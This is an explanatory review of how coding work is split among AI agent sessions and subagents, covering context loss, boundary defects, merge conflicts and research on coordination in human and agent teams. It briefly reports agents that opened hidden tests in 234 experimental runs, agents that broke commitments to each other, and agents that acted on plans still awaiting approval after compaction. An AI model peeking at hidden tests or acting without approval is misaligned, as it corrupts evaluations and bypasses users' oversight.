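# Dividing software work among AI coding sessions and subagents: defects at the boundaries and how to prevent them

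## How coding work is divided among AI contexts, and how the parts can fail to fit

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read a program's files, edit them and run commands such as the program's tests. Developers often divide work on one program among several agents, or among several sessions with one agent. Each agent or session then has only part of the relevant information, and pieces that work alone may fail when combined. Teams of human programmers have always had this problem, and software engineering researchers have long studied it. Whether AI agents have it too matters in practice now that most coding tools can split a job. In March, Willison (2026) linked to documentation for this feature in seven of them.

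### What a context holds and what drops out of it

At any moment, a model can use only the text in its *context*, which consists of its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has read, and the output of commands. The context window is the maximum size of the context, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *Context window*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, gives a limit of 1 million tokens for the company's recent models.

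A *session* is one continuous run of an agent. As Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains, each new session starts with a fresh context window and none of the earlier conversation, unless the user reopens the old one. Only what is on disk carries over: the code, a file of project instructions called CLAUDE.md, and a file of notes that the tool writes for its own use, of which the first 200 lines or 25KB load at the start. Reasons that nobody wrote down are lost. Suppose an agent finds that a popular caching library corrupts dates, so it writes a small cache of its own. The agent in the next session sees the small cache but not the reason for it, and may well put the library back to simplify the code.

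Long sessions also lose information before they end. When the window is nearly full, Claude Code condenses the conversation into a summary, a step called compaction. It then re-reads up to five of the most recently modified files it has touched, but restores only the location of any file over 5,000 tokens. The user's requests and key pieces of code survive, but detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case analysis of compaction, reports users' complaints that agents afterwards revive approaches the user had already rejected, redo finished work, or act on plans still awaiting approval. These are complaints rather than measurements, and the analysis notes that an agent in this state can still have its plan and its files. In the one session it examined, however, a decision made before compaction was lost, and the agent's behaviour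 changed as a result.

A *subagent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task in a separate context. The *orchestrator*, which product documentation tends to call the "main agent", is the agent that divides the task, briefs the subagents and collects their results. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent normally can't see the orchestrator's conversation or the files the orchestrator has read. It works from a message written by the orchestrator, the project instructions and a snapshot of the repository's status taken at the start of the orchestrator's session. Two built-in research subagents don't receive the instructions or the snapshot. A *fork*, by contrast, starts with a copy of the whole conversation. Subagents and forks both return only a final result, usually a summary, to the orchestrator.

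This separation is deliberate. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the equivalent page for the company's agent Codex, recommends it as a way to keep logs and dead ends out of the main conversation, where they would bury the requirements and decisions. But information can be lost in both directions. A subagent's summary may omit a detail that another part of the program depends on, and the orchestrator may fail to pass on a detail it has. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) counted some cases of the latter. In its test system, the coding subagent received two free-text fields, "task" and "context", and each call opened a new conversation. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), there were failures involving a data field whose name the orchestrator had but did not include in any call. These were mostly in compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds averaged a score of 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the rest. Harder builds may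 also have had more details to pass on, so the lost detail may not explain the whole difference. A missing field name is relatively easy to spot, but *AppSci-Bench* warns that most of this information loss is hard to measure.

Garg (2026) writes in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that only the orchestrator comes to understand why the design is as it is, and that the subagents are disposable. Two of the four subagents in Garg's session were working on the same area of the code, and each had to work out the architecture from scratch before it could begin. This is one engineer's account of one session, but the repeated work follows directly from how the tools start a subagent.

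### Three ways of dividing the work

Nearly all of this happens in git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. A *repository* holds a program's files and their history. A *commit* is one recorded set of changes. A *branch* is a separate line of commits, where someone can work without disturbing the main version. To *merge* is to combine two branches into one. A *pull request* is a proposal to merge changes, which others can review before accepting it.

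When an orchestrator divides a single request among subagents, at least one context has held the whole request. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, trace a run in which the agent Kimi Code had to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequences. The orchestrator wrote the shared code itself, then handed 22 subcommands to 20 subagents in one batch, giving each its own files and a description of the interface (the functions and data formats through which the parts connect). Such an orchestrator is well placed to compare the parts when they come back, but this one waited for the whole batch until the 40-minute limit expired and never compared them. The program it left behind passed 92 of 440 tests.

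Successive sessions divide the work in time. A later session has the earlier one's finished code, which gives it more to go on than a subagent working in parallel with others, but it can't ask the earlier session questions. Informal agreements are especially fragile between sessions. *Relic* (2026) describes two agents that agree to update to the latest shared code, rerun the tests and get a review before merging. Even if both follow this agreement perfectly, nothing automatically binds a third agent that later replaces one of them.

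Agents may also work for different people who don't know each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one developer wants a list's sorting to ignore case and another wants an option for descending order. Each developer's agent rewrites the same line of code, correctly for its own request. A single agent with both requests would write one line that does both, but here no context contains both. A central planner is not an obvious remedy, since in a large codebase it would have to gather requests from thousands of people before any work could start.

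### Three layers of conflict

Conflicts between two sets of changes are typically divided into three types, which differ in how easy they are to notice. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, call them textual, build and semantic conflicts. *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (2021), a survey of merging tools, uses much the same scheme with slightly different names.

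A *textual conflict* arises when both sides edit the same lines, or one side deletes what the other has edited. For example, if one branch changes a loop's count from 10 to 5 and the other changes it from 10 to 20, git stops the merge until someone resolves the conflict. In a *build conflict*, git merges the text without reporting a conflict, but the result does not compile. Typically, one side adds a required input to a function while the other adds a call elsewhere that omits it. In a *semantic conflict*, the code merges and compiles, but the program behaves incorrectly.

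Mediratta and colleagues give a short example of the last layer, in which a lookup function returns a list but the code that calls it is written for a dictionary (a table of values looked up by key). In Python, the mismatch might look like this.

```python
# written by one agent
def scores(team):
    return [("ana", 3), ("bo", 5)]

# written by another agent, in another file
ana = scores("core")["ana"]     # expects {"ana": 3, "bo": 5}
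```

The two agents edited different files, so git reports no conflict. The first agent's tests check that the function returns the right list of pairs, and they pass. The second agent's tests replace the function with a stand-in that returns a dictionary, and they pass too. Only the combined program stops with an error. The mistake would be harder to notice if the caller only checked whether "ana" is in the result, because the list would give false where a dictionary would give true, and no error would appear. In a language such as Java or Rust, which checks the types of data before a program runs, the compiler would reject the same mismatch, making it a build conflict. The layer at which the mismatch appears therefore depends on the language and the checks in use as much as on the mistake.

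To detect semantic conflicts automatically, researchers need a definition that does not require guessing what the programmers wanted. *RefFilter* (2025) uses *interference*. Two independent changes to a base version interfere if the merged version fails to preserve behaviour that either change established alone, or base behaviour that neither change touched. Some interference is intentional, so this definition only approximates a conflict.

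A *boundary defect* is a fault that appears only when separately made parts are combined, though each part may pass its own tests. All three layers can produce one. So can a second session that builds directly on a first session's code but misunderstands what that code does. Git gives no warning in that case because there are no parallel branches to merge. Missing work is not a boundary defect. For example, the rebuilt seqtk responded to its `seq` command with "unrecognized command" because the subagent assigned to write that command never did. Li and colleagues also found actual boundary defects in a Kimi Code run that reconstructed a Python file-handling package. One subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as an integer, but the subagent writing the tests expected text such as "755". The first test run on the combined package reported nine failures from this and similar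 mismatches, which the orchestrator had to reconcile.

### Conway and Parnas

Two old ideas explain why such faults would be expected where different workers' parts meet. Melvin Conway's article *How Do Committees Invent?*, published in the magazine *Datamation* in April 1968, introduced the first. It argued that organizations that design systems must produce designs that are "copies of the communication structures of these organizations" (as quoted by Chaco Canyon; the version in O'Reilly's *Conway's Law and System Design* adds that this happens "inevitably"). Conway held that the structure of a system maps onto the structure of the organization, so that where two parts interact, the groups responsible for them are also in contact. Later researchers turned the idea into a measure, socio-technical congruence, which compares the coordination that a program's structure requires with the coordination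 that takes place.

Subagents that report only to an orchestrator don't communicate with each other directly. If Conway's law also applies to agents, the interface between two subagents' parts will be properly designed only when the orchestrator thinks to design it, and otherwise each subagent will guess. This prediction needs testing because Conway was writing about people. Two copies of one model might guess alike more often than two strangers would, and both can read the code in the repository.

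The other idea concerns where to divide the work. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, starts by defining a module as "a responsibility assignment" instead of a piece of program, so the paper is as much about dividing labour as code. Its example is a program that takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order.

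Parnas divides this program into modules in two ways. The first follows the flowchart, with separate modules for reading, rotating, sorting and printing that all work directly on the same tables in memory. The second gives each module a design decision to hide. A "line storage" module, for instance, offers functions such as "return character *c* of word *w* in line *r*", and no other module depends on how it stores the lines. Changing how the characters are packed would mean changing every module in the flowchart version, but only the line storage module in the second. The division also affects how soon people can work independently, because the flowchart version's table formats take joint effort to design, whereas function names and parameter types can be settled quickly. The finished programs might even be identical when they run, but the two divisions differ in how much each worker has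 to know about the others' work.

Parnas therefore advises starting with a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and making a module to hide each one. In the lookup example, that module could be a function that takes a team and a name and returns one number, so callers would not need to know whether it uses a list or a dictionary. Both sides would still have to agree on the function's name and inputs. The advice is also easy to misapply. Parnas admits to a design error in the paper's second, better version, which promised the rotations in a particular order when no caller needed one. The paper's evidence is thin by present standards. It is a worked example about a program that a good programmer could finish in a week or two, and Parnas calls the claim that the second version is easier to understand a "subjective judgment".

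### Why the comparison has to be with a single agent

A single agent with every requirement in its context also writes bugs, some of them at the interfaces between its own functions. A mismatch in code that several agents wrote is therefore weak evidence that dividing the work caused it. Testing for that requires running the same job twice with the same model, tools and requirements, once with one agent that has everything and once with several agents that each have a part, and checking whether the divided version has interface faults that the undivided version lacks.

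A lower success rate for divided work doesn't show that the parts failed to fit, either. Li and colleagues ran three commercial agents on 354 tasks with subagents switched on and off, under the same time limits. Claude Code solved 83% of the short tasks alone and 59% with subagents, though subagents helped it on the longest tasks. The researchers read all the runs with subagents on and labeled 804 instances of failure. The most common labels were too many subagents for the available time (154) and subagents that stopped before they had finished (128). Only 5 instances were labeled as a missing agreement between agents about an interface. At least with these tools, much of what goes wrong in divided work is poor time management, not a problem of fit.

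Mediratta and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the boundary. Each task in their benchmark, ParallACT, has two requirements that a single program can satisfy. In *complementary* pairs, the two parts must share an interface, as in the lookup example. In *contradictory* pairs, both requests change the same code in ways that clash unless someone reconciles them. A pair counts as a *joint success* if the combined program meets both requirements. When one agent had both requirements, Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, succeeded on 86% of complementary pairs and 62% of contradictory pairs. With two agents, each unaware of the other, the figures were 57% and 16%.

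The researchers' analysis of the failures matters more than the drop. Ordinary implementation errors made up 92% of the single agent's failures. On contradictory pairs, in 58% of the parallel agents' failures, each half passed its own tests but no combination of the halves passed the joint tests. Nearly all of those also produced a textual conflict, which git would have flagged. On complementary pairs, in 53% of the failures, the halves merged cleanly but broke because they differed over a name, a function's inputs or the shape of the data. Skill at the separate tasks does not seem to be the limiting factor. When the researchers let agents debug against the tests on contradictory pairs, the single agent reached 98%, while the two parallel agents, each with the tests for its own half, reached 38%.

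*The Specification Gap* (2026) repeated this kind of comparison with instructions at several levels of detail. Two agents did worse than one by 25 to 39 percentage points at every level, with both models tested. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that boundary defects exist among AI agents and are distinct from ordinary bugs. They are much weaker evidence of how common such defects are. Mediratta and colleagues kept only contradictory pairs in which two correct solutions fail the joint tests when stacked or merged by git, and only complementary pairs in which neither solution works without the other, whereas ordinary repositories contain plenty of work that does not interact at all.

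## Finding which parts depend on each other: the method and the record from human teams

Dividing the work in a repository requires finding the parts that interact. Reading the code reveals some of them, such as a function in one file that calls a function in another, but misses others. For example, one file may save a report to disk and another may load it, with no call between them. A change to the format in the first file will then break the second. Programmers who maintain both files learn to change them together, and the repository's history records those changes. A *co-change dependency*, which researchers often call a logical dependency, is a link inferred from how often two files changed together.

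Marcelo Cataldo, James Herbsleb and their collaborators used these links to build socio-technical congruence, the measure descended from Conway's idea. *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013) defines the measure and tests it at two companies. Cataldo and Herbsleb use co-change because they had found in earlier work that it was a better predictor of the need to coordinate than the links visible in the code itself.

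### From file histories to coordination requirements

The calculation starts from two tables of numbers. TA (for task assignment) has a row for each worker and a column for each file, with a 1 wherever that worker changed that file. TD (for task dependency) has a row and a column for each file, and each cell holds the number of times that two files changed together in earlier pieces of work. Then

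CR = TA × TD × TAᵀ

where TAᵀ is TA with its rows and columns swapped. The result has a row and a column for each worker. Its cell for two workers takes every pairing of a file that one of them changed with a file that the other changed, and adds up the co-change counts. If the total is above zero, the two have a *coordination requirement*.

Suppose three agents share a program of four files. Agent A changes f1 and f2, B changes f3, and C changes f4. In the past, f1 and f2 changed together four times, f1 and f3 five times, and f3 and f4 twice.

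```
TA    f1  f2  f3  f4          TD    f1  f2  f3  f4
A      1   1   0   0          f1     0   4   5   0
B      0   0   1   0          f2     4   0   0   0
C      0   0   0   1          f3     5   0   0   2
                              f4     0   0   2   0
```

Multiplying TA by TD gives each agent a row showing how strongly its files are tied to every file. The rows are 4, 4, 5, 0 for A; 5, 0, 0, 2 for B; and 0, 0, 2, 0 for C. Multiplying the result by TAᵀ adds up, within each row, the columns for each agent's files.

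```
CR     A   B   C
A      8   5   0
B      5   0   2
C      0   2   0
```

So A and B need to coordinate (5), and so do B and C (2), but A and C do not. The 8 in A's own cell is the tie between f1 and f2, counted once in each direction. The measure leaves out this number because one context holds both files.

A third table, CA (for actual coordination), marks the pairs of workers who have some link with each other. Congruence is the share of coordination requirements that also have a link:

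congruence = (pairs nonzero in both CR and CA) ÷ (pairs nonzero in CR)

If A and B work from a shared brief and C works from a separate one, congruence is 1/2. Adding a link between A and C would not raise it, because their work doesn't require them to coordinate. If a single agent has all four files, there are no coordination requirements, so the denominator is zero and congruence is undefined.

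The ratio ignores how heavy each dependency is, so linking B and C while leaving A and B apart would also score 1/2, although it leaves the heavier dependency uncovered. It also covers only direct dependencies. If B alters f3 to suit A's new f1, C's f4 may break, but A and C score zero. Cataldo and Herbsleb cite work by Sosa and colleagues on a complex product, where people often did talk across indirect dependencies like this one, which tended to improve quality. The diagonal of TD can be zero here because no two agents touch the same file. Where they do, the diagonal has to hold the number of times each file changed, or two agents editing one isolated file would look independent.

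In the studies of human teams, researchers filled in TA afterwards from the files people had changed. Someone planning a division would have to guess which files each agent will touch, and could then compare plans. For instance, giving f3 to A as well would leave only one requirement, between A and C, with a strength of 2. A newly written program has no history to guess from, and commits that bundle unrelated changes create meaningless links.

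### What should count as a link between agents

Applying the measure to agents is an inference from its use with people, and the hard part is deciding what goes in CA. Even for people, Cataldo and Herbsleb used several versions of the table. They based one on membership of the same team and another on working at the same site. For one company they built two more, from comments on the same work request and from chat conversations. A shared team or site gives people an opportunity to coordinate, whereas comments and chat are evidence that they talked.

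For subagents, a shared brief is a better candidate for a link than a common orchestrator, provided that the brief contains the detail on which the two files depend. Counting a common orchestrator, the loosest rule, would make every pair qualify, so congruence would always be 1. A brief saying that a function "returns a team's scores" lacks the necessary detail if the agent on one side of the function expects a list and the agent on the other expects a dictionary. This is why *The Specification Gap* recommends that specifications include constraints on data structures as well as descriptions of behaviour.

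Message counts are easy to collect but can be a misleading measure of which agents work together. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded every message, file write and file read in 1,902 runs, in which up to sixteen copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small Python programs together. Much of the messaging was a round of introductions early in the run. To exclude these greetings, the researchers linked two agents in their network only if one had sent the other at least two messages.

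Agents can message each other repeatedly without settling the important point. One of their tasks was an eight-step invoice calculation. The agent for step seven was told to pass the tax on unrounded, and the agent for step eight was told to round every figure once at the end. Teams of two and four agents, in which one agent had both steps, succeeded in nine runs out of ten. With eight agents and one step each, all ten runs failed over whether to round at each step or at the end, although the transcripts show that the agents discussed rounding every time. A congruence score based on messages would probably have been perfect for that boundary. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of pairs of coding agents, found similar weaknesses, including agents that broke commitments to each other.

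The same experiments also produced the opposite case. In a chain of sixteen steps with sixteen agents, the average agent kept up an exchange with only 0.28 named partners. In twelve of the twenty runs, agents sent only broadcasts to the whole team. All twenty runs succeeded because each agent could read the files that earlier steps had produced. These teams had near-perfect congruence if a broadcast counts as linking every pair of agents, but almost none if only named messages count. The passes are weaker evidence than the failures, because agents could access the hidden tests during the main experiments and opened them in 234 runs.

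A stricter rule would fit both cases better. It would count two agents as linked when one of them, before finishing, has read the same statement of the shared decision that the other is following. The statement could be in a message, a brief or a file, so the rule would also cover successive sessions that share files. Someone would still have to judge whether the statement settles the question, because counting messages can't show that. Mediratta and colleagues treat the available channel and the agents' use of it as separate possible limits on coordination, and a measure of links mainly captures the channel.

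### Coordination and failures in commercial software

Cataldo and Herbsleb examined whether low congruence leads to defects at two companies. The first made a data storage product and had 114 developers in eight teams at three sites in North America. The data from this company cover 39 months and the product's first four releases. The second made embedded software for cars and had 380 developers in 37 teams at eight sites in Europe and India. Its data cover 65 months. Both programs had millions of lines of code, and each component belonged to exactly one team. The car software company had the more mature product and the more settled processes.

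The outcome was whether developers had to change a file to fix a field defect (one reported after release). The car software had very few field defects, since one can force a recall, so for that software the researchers used defects found during integration and system testing. They gave each file the median congruence of the modification requests (units of work such as a fix or a feature) that had changed it. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes with one factor while the others stay fixed. Besides congruence, the factors were the file's size, the average number of lines changed in it, the number of its co-change dependencies, how densely its co-change partners were linked to each other, and how many coordination requirements its most connected developer had.

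*Structural congruence*, the version that counts two people as linked if they belong to the same team, was associated with fewer failures at both companies. Moving from the lowest observed value to the highest lowered a file's estimated probability of failure by a relative 18.6% at the storage company (from 0.156 to 0.421) and 7.6% at the car company (from 0.009 to 0.891). A file with a 50% chance of failure at the bottom of the storage company's range would therefore have about a 41% chance at the top. Congruence by site mattered only at the car company. Only the storage company had records of chat and comments, and congruence in each was also associated with fewer failures.

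The same study also found that a file was much less likely to fail when its co-change partners were densely linked with each other. From the lowest to the highest observed density, the estimated probability of failure fell by 71.6% at the storage company and 90.4% at the car company. The arrangement of the dependencies therefore mattered far more than whether the people on either side of them shared a team.

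Modification requests also took fewer days to resolve when congruence was higher. Each version of congruence had a small effect, but together they were the second most important factor at the storage company and the third at the car company, behind various kinds of experience.

Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, started from the organization chart. They studied Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code and several thousand engineers, and tried to predict which of its 3,404 binaries (the compiled files that make up the product) would fail in the six months after release. They used eight measures:

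- the number of engineers who had edited the binary and still worked at the company
- the number who had edited it and since left
- the number of edits
- how far down the management hierarchy one manager's staff accounted for at least 75% of the edits
- the size of that manager's staff relative to the larger organization around it
- the share of edits that came from the owning organization
- the share of the editing engineers who reported to that manager
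- the number of organizations that had each made more than 10% of the edits

The researchers fitted a model to a random two-thirds of the binaries, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. They also built models from five kinds of measure that engineers use more often. Precision is the share of binaries flagged as failure-prone that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

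| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Code churn (how much the code changed) | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The study shows that who worked on the code, and their place in the company's structure, gave information about failures that the code's size and complexity did not capture as well. This is a looser claim than Conway's law, which people often take the result to support. None of the eight measures covers whether engineers whose code was connected had coordinated, so the study does not test congruence, and several of the measures concern ownership instead. The comparison with churn is also imperfect, because both models include the number of edits to a binary.

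### How quickly the requirements change

A list of coordination requirements goes out of date. Cataldo and Herbsleb recomputed CR each month and counted the requirements that had not existed the month before. At the storage company, an average engineer had 27.2 requirements in a month, of which 2.9 (about a tenth) were new. At the car company, 5.3 out of 25.8 (about a fifth) were new. In some months the share passed 30%. Many of the new requirements crossed team boundaries, and some were between people who had not needed to coordinate for at least three months. The car company's requirements were no steadier, despite its mature processes.

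Structural congruence also declined over time at both companies. Each team had been given its own components, which at first kept many of the dependencies inside a team. As the programs grew, new dependencies appeared between components, and the team structure matched them less and less. At the storage company, the 18 developers who made half of all the changes adapted by using chat and comments to reach the right people in other teams. The other developers used the same channels but never reached high congruence through them.

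This suggests that a division of files among agents that worked well one month may need checking before the next large job. The parallel is loose, because an orchestrator can redraw its assignments for every request, whereas a company rarely reorganizes 37 teams. But new dependencies would still appear, and an orchestrator that reused last month's division would miss them.

### Open-source projects and IBM

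*In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues, 2021), the largest study of the question, found no relationship. It examined 25 open-source projects, including the database HBase and the data-processing system Spark, over periods of three to more than ten years. It searched the records for cases where two developers changed the same file, or each changed one of two files that depend on each other. Each case counted in the project's favour if the two developers also communicated and against it if they did not. A file's congruence is the balance between the favourable and unfavourable cases around it.

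The researchers defined dependencies in three ways: by co-change, by links in the code such as function calls, and by similar wording in comments. They took communication data from mailing lists and issue trackers. They divided each project's history into three-month windows and tried several kinds of regression, with controls such as a file's length and the number of developers who had worked on it. They compared congruence with bugs per line and with churn in the same, next and previous windows. The patterns were far from random, so the method was detecting real structure in how people worked. But congruence rarely accounted for more than 10% of the combined weight of the factors in a model, and often for less than 5%. More congruence went with fewer bugs in some windows and with more bugs in others.

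Mauerer and colleagues argue that their disagreement with Cataldo's group is mostly about interpretation. In the earlier work on how long requests took to resolve, the coefficient for structural congruence had a magnitude of 0.05, compared with 0.4 for the request's priority and 0.31 for the size of the change. An effect that small may be statistically detectable but still not worth a manager's time, since reorganizing a team is much harder than changing a request's priority. This argument is persuasive for human teams but applies less well to agents, because giving two subagents the same paragraph of instructions takes very little effort, and even a small reduction in defects might justify it.

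*The Study of Socio-technical Coordination Using A Socio-technical Congruence Model* (Kwan, 2011) reports mixed results from IBM. The 151 developers studied were building Rational Team Concert, a tool for software teams, and used the tool itself to do so. Kwan examined 191 builds (attempts to assemble the product from its current source code), of which 131 succeeded. Kwan counted two developers as needing to coordinate if, within one build, they had changed the same file or files that belonged to the same set of changes, and as linked if both had commented on the same work item, the record of a task.

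On average, only a third of the requirements had a link. Higher congruence went with more success in continuous builds, which mainly involved developers at one site, but with less success in integration builds, which combined the work of teams in different places. Kwan also devised a weighted version of the measure that accounts for how many dependencies two people share, and found that builds with larger gaps in coordination were more likely to succeed, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

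These effects are uncertain. Kwan's simplest model assumed that congruence had the same effect on all builds, and that effect was not statistically significant. It became significant when the model let the effect vary with build type and date, but that model had 19 terms fitted to 191 builds, only 60 of which had failed. With so many terms and so few failures, a model can easily pick up patterns that would not recur.

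Thirty of the 32 builds with zero congruence succeeded, as did 26 of the 28 with full congruence. Both groups did much better than the average build, so congruence probably wasn't the reason. The number of authors is a more likely explanation. A build with two authors contains only one pair, so it can score only 0 or 1, and Kwan found that builds with fewer authors were more likely to succeed. In *Identifying Coordination Problems in Software Development*, Amrit, van Hillegersberg and Kumar (2012) interpret the IBM results as showing little relation between congruence and success for most builds, because developers had other ways to coordinate, and conclude that the effect of congruence depends on the setting.

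### Why the results differ

How much of the work everyone can see is a more plausible explanation for the studies' different results than whether the project belongs to a company or is open source. Three of the four studies fit the idea that companies depend on deliberate coordination and open-source projects do not, but the IBM study doesn't. Cataldo and Herbsleb also cite Wagstrom and colleagues, who found that congruence went with better individual performance in open-source projects. IBM's tool notified people when someone attached changes to a task they were following, and Kwan notes that open-source developers likewise coordinate around the code and the mailing list. People can then adjust to each other without communicating directly, and a count of exchanges will miss it. Agents sharing a repository can also read the code, but a subagent that has already read a file won't learn of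 a later change unless something prompts it to look again.

The studies also measured different things. The falls of 18.6% and 7.6% come from team membership, which brings meetings, shared habits and years of acquaintance. Mauerer and colleagues had no teams to work with, so they counted written exchanges. They examined each file over three months, whereas Cataldo and Herbsleb checked whether a file ever needed a fix for a field defect in a release. Mauerer and colleagues suggest that any real effect must lie at a higher level than pairs of files, and the Windows result is compatible with that because it concerns whole binaries and organizations. Differences in measurement can't explain everything, though, since written exchanges in chat and comments also went with fewer failures at the storage company.

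If many conversations go unrecorded, researchers will label pairs of developers who talked as unlinked, and a real effect will look weaker than it is. Mauerer and colleagues think this unlikely to have mattered, since projects that run on email leave little room for hidden discussion, and their results barely changed when they left out the issue trackers. But in HBase the typical file had no favourable patterns and at least one unfavourable one. Either most developers there worked on connected code without coordinating, or they coordinated in ways that email and issue trackers do not show. The IBM team customarily wrote up private conversations as comments, but Kwan still expected the measured congruence to be too low. Missing records could hide a benefit, but they do not easily explain why the relation was reversed in the integration builds.

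This problem would be smaller with agents because tools can log nearly everything that passes between them, although Destefanis and Aste note that their record missed files read through the command line. Two developers with no recorded exchange may still know each other from years of working in the same building, but two subagents with no message, brief or file in common have no such acquaintance. The human studies may therefore understate how much a missing link affects agents. On the other hand, copies of one model may make similar guesses even without communicating.

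Confounding is the most serious difficulty, because difficult work both requires more coordination and fails more often. Trouble can also lead people to communicate more. Kwan observed that developers commented more when a task turned out to be complicated, which would make well-coordinated builds look worse than they were. Measuring coordination by team membership largely avoids this problem, since people rarely changed teams because a file was giving trouble. At the storage company, fewer than 1% moved between groups. However, a request with low structural congruence reaches into several teams' components, so it may be harder however well people coordinate. The analysis of failures controlled for characteristics of the file and its dependencies, but not for how many components a request touched.

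A company can't settle the matter by randomly forbidding half of its connected developers to speak to each other, but the equivalent experiment is easy with agents. An experimenter can take one set of files, compute CR from their history, and give the shared brief to a random half of the pairs that need it. Any difference in boundary defects would then come from the brief, because chance alone would have decided which pairs received it.

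## Deciding whether to divide a task: factored cognition and its critics

Two agents have to coordinate only because someone gave them connected work, so dividing a task is worthwhile only if the benefit outweighs the risk that the parts won't fit together.

### What a division gains

Some jobs are too big for one context. A window of 1 million tokens can't hold a program of several million lines, and during a long job it also fills up with command output and abandoned attempts. Other jobs would fit but take too long. Three of the subagents in Garg's session ran at the same time, for about 12, 7 and 5½ minutes, so Garg waited about 12 minutes for them instead of nearly 25.

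Garg thinks the main benefit is a less cluttered main conversation, which OpenAI's documentation also gives as a benefit. In the same session, the orchestrator twice checked on progress by loading a subagent's full transcript. Each check added tens of thousands of tokens to the context, where they stayed for every later turn. Garg doubts that larger context windows will solve this, because extra text makes it harder for a model to pick out what matters even when there is room. Garg calls this a belief and has not measured it.

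There is some evidence that old text does harm, though it comes from puzzles. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave four models the rules of a puzzle and its winning strategy, and asked for every move. They tried three arrangements:

- one call wrote out the whole solution
- a model made as many moves as it could manage, then restarted from the current position with its history wiped
- each move went to a fresh call, which received only the rules, the strategy and the current position

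Making one move per call was generally the most reliable approach. It usually beat restarts, so short contexts alone did not explain its advantage. GPT-5.2, the most recent of the four models, was an exception and did better with restarts on the larger puzzles.

Puzzles like these favor division because a model needs only the current position to continue, so it loses nothing when the earlier history is discarded. But a coding session's history also holds the reasons for its decisions. The experiment therefore shows that old text can hurt performance, but not how much of a coding session an agent can safely discard, or how well a current model would handle a million tokens of source code.

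Dividing a task can raise or lower its cost. The cost rises when several agents read the same files, because each reading is billed. It can fall when a small, fully specified part goes to a cheaper model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) compared models on a puzzle divided into single moves. Among the commercial models, the small gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost, although the reasoning model o3-mini made fewer mistakes per move.

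### Factored cognition

Several years before coding agents became common, AI safety researchers proposed *factored cognition*, the idea that many workers who each see only a small subproblem could together solve very hard problems. *Factored Cognition*, a primer from Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on the idea, describes it as breaking reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Ought wanted to make reasoning easier to supervise, since a person can check a series of small, explicit steps more easily than an answer from one long process nobody can follow.

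Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a way to train models on tasks too hard for any person to demonstrate or judge. They called it *iterated amplification*. It has four parts, which run side by side:

1. A person, H, receives a question and thinks of a useful subquestion. A copy of the model, X, answers it. After several such exchanges, H answers the original question.
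2. A second model learns from these records to imitate H, so that H does not have to take part every time.
3. The imitator and copies of X answer many more questions in the same way.
4. X learns to give those answers directly.

At first X answers at random, so H correctly answers only the questions H can manage alone. X learns to answer those, which lets H tackle slightly harder ones with X's help, and so on. Christiano calls the idealised version HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person with a little time to think can pass subquestions to others in the same position, who can pass on subquestions of their own, without limit. If each person asks two subquestions, the tenth level down has 1,024 people.

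In one task from the 2018 experiments, a table gives, for every number from 1 to 64, the number that comes next. Suppose H has to find the number five steps after 3. H asks one copy of X for the number two steps after 3 and gets 17, then asks another copy for the number two steps after 17 and gets 40. H then looks up what follows 40. Each copy of X can read the whole table but does not know H's original question or what H asked the other copies. H sees only questions and answers, never the whole table. A subagent is in much the same position as X, since it can read the repository but not the orchestrator's conversation, though an orchestrator usually knows much more than H does.

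X learned five tasks of this sort nearly as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It also needed far fewer outside examples, using between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program played the part of H, so, as Christiano and colleagues note, the experiments did not test whether anyone can find a good division of a messy problem.

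The method also depends on being able to state each subproblem briefly. Christiano and colleagues hope that H can break a question about a hundred-page design document into questions about smaller and smaller parts, until each question depends on an isolated fact. Some questions about software work like this. To find out whether anything in a program deletes customer records, an orchestrator can ask about each file separately and combine the answers. It is much less clear how to divide the question of how the program should store customer records.

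Amplification can tolerate a poorer division of work than a coding tool can. For Christiano and colleagues, it would be enough if ten agents together did 10% better than one, because the next round of training builds on the improvement, but that gain would disappoint someone paying for ten coding agents. They also accept that solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole, and they think the trained model may end up considering it as a whole. Amplification divides tasks to produce training data, so even if it works, that wouldn't show that programs are best written in pieces.

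### Programming in ten-minute turns

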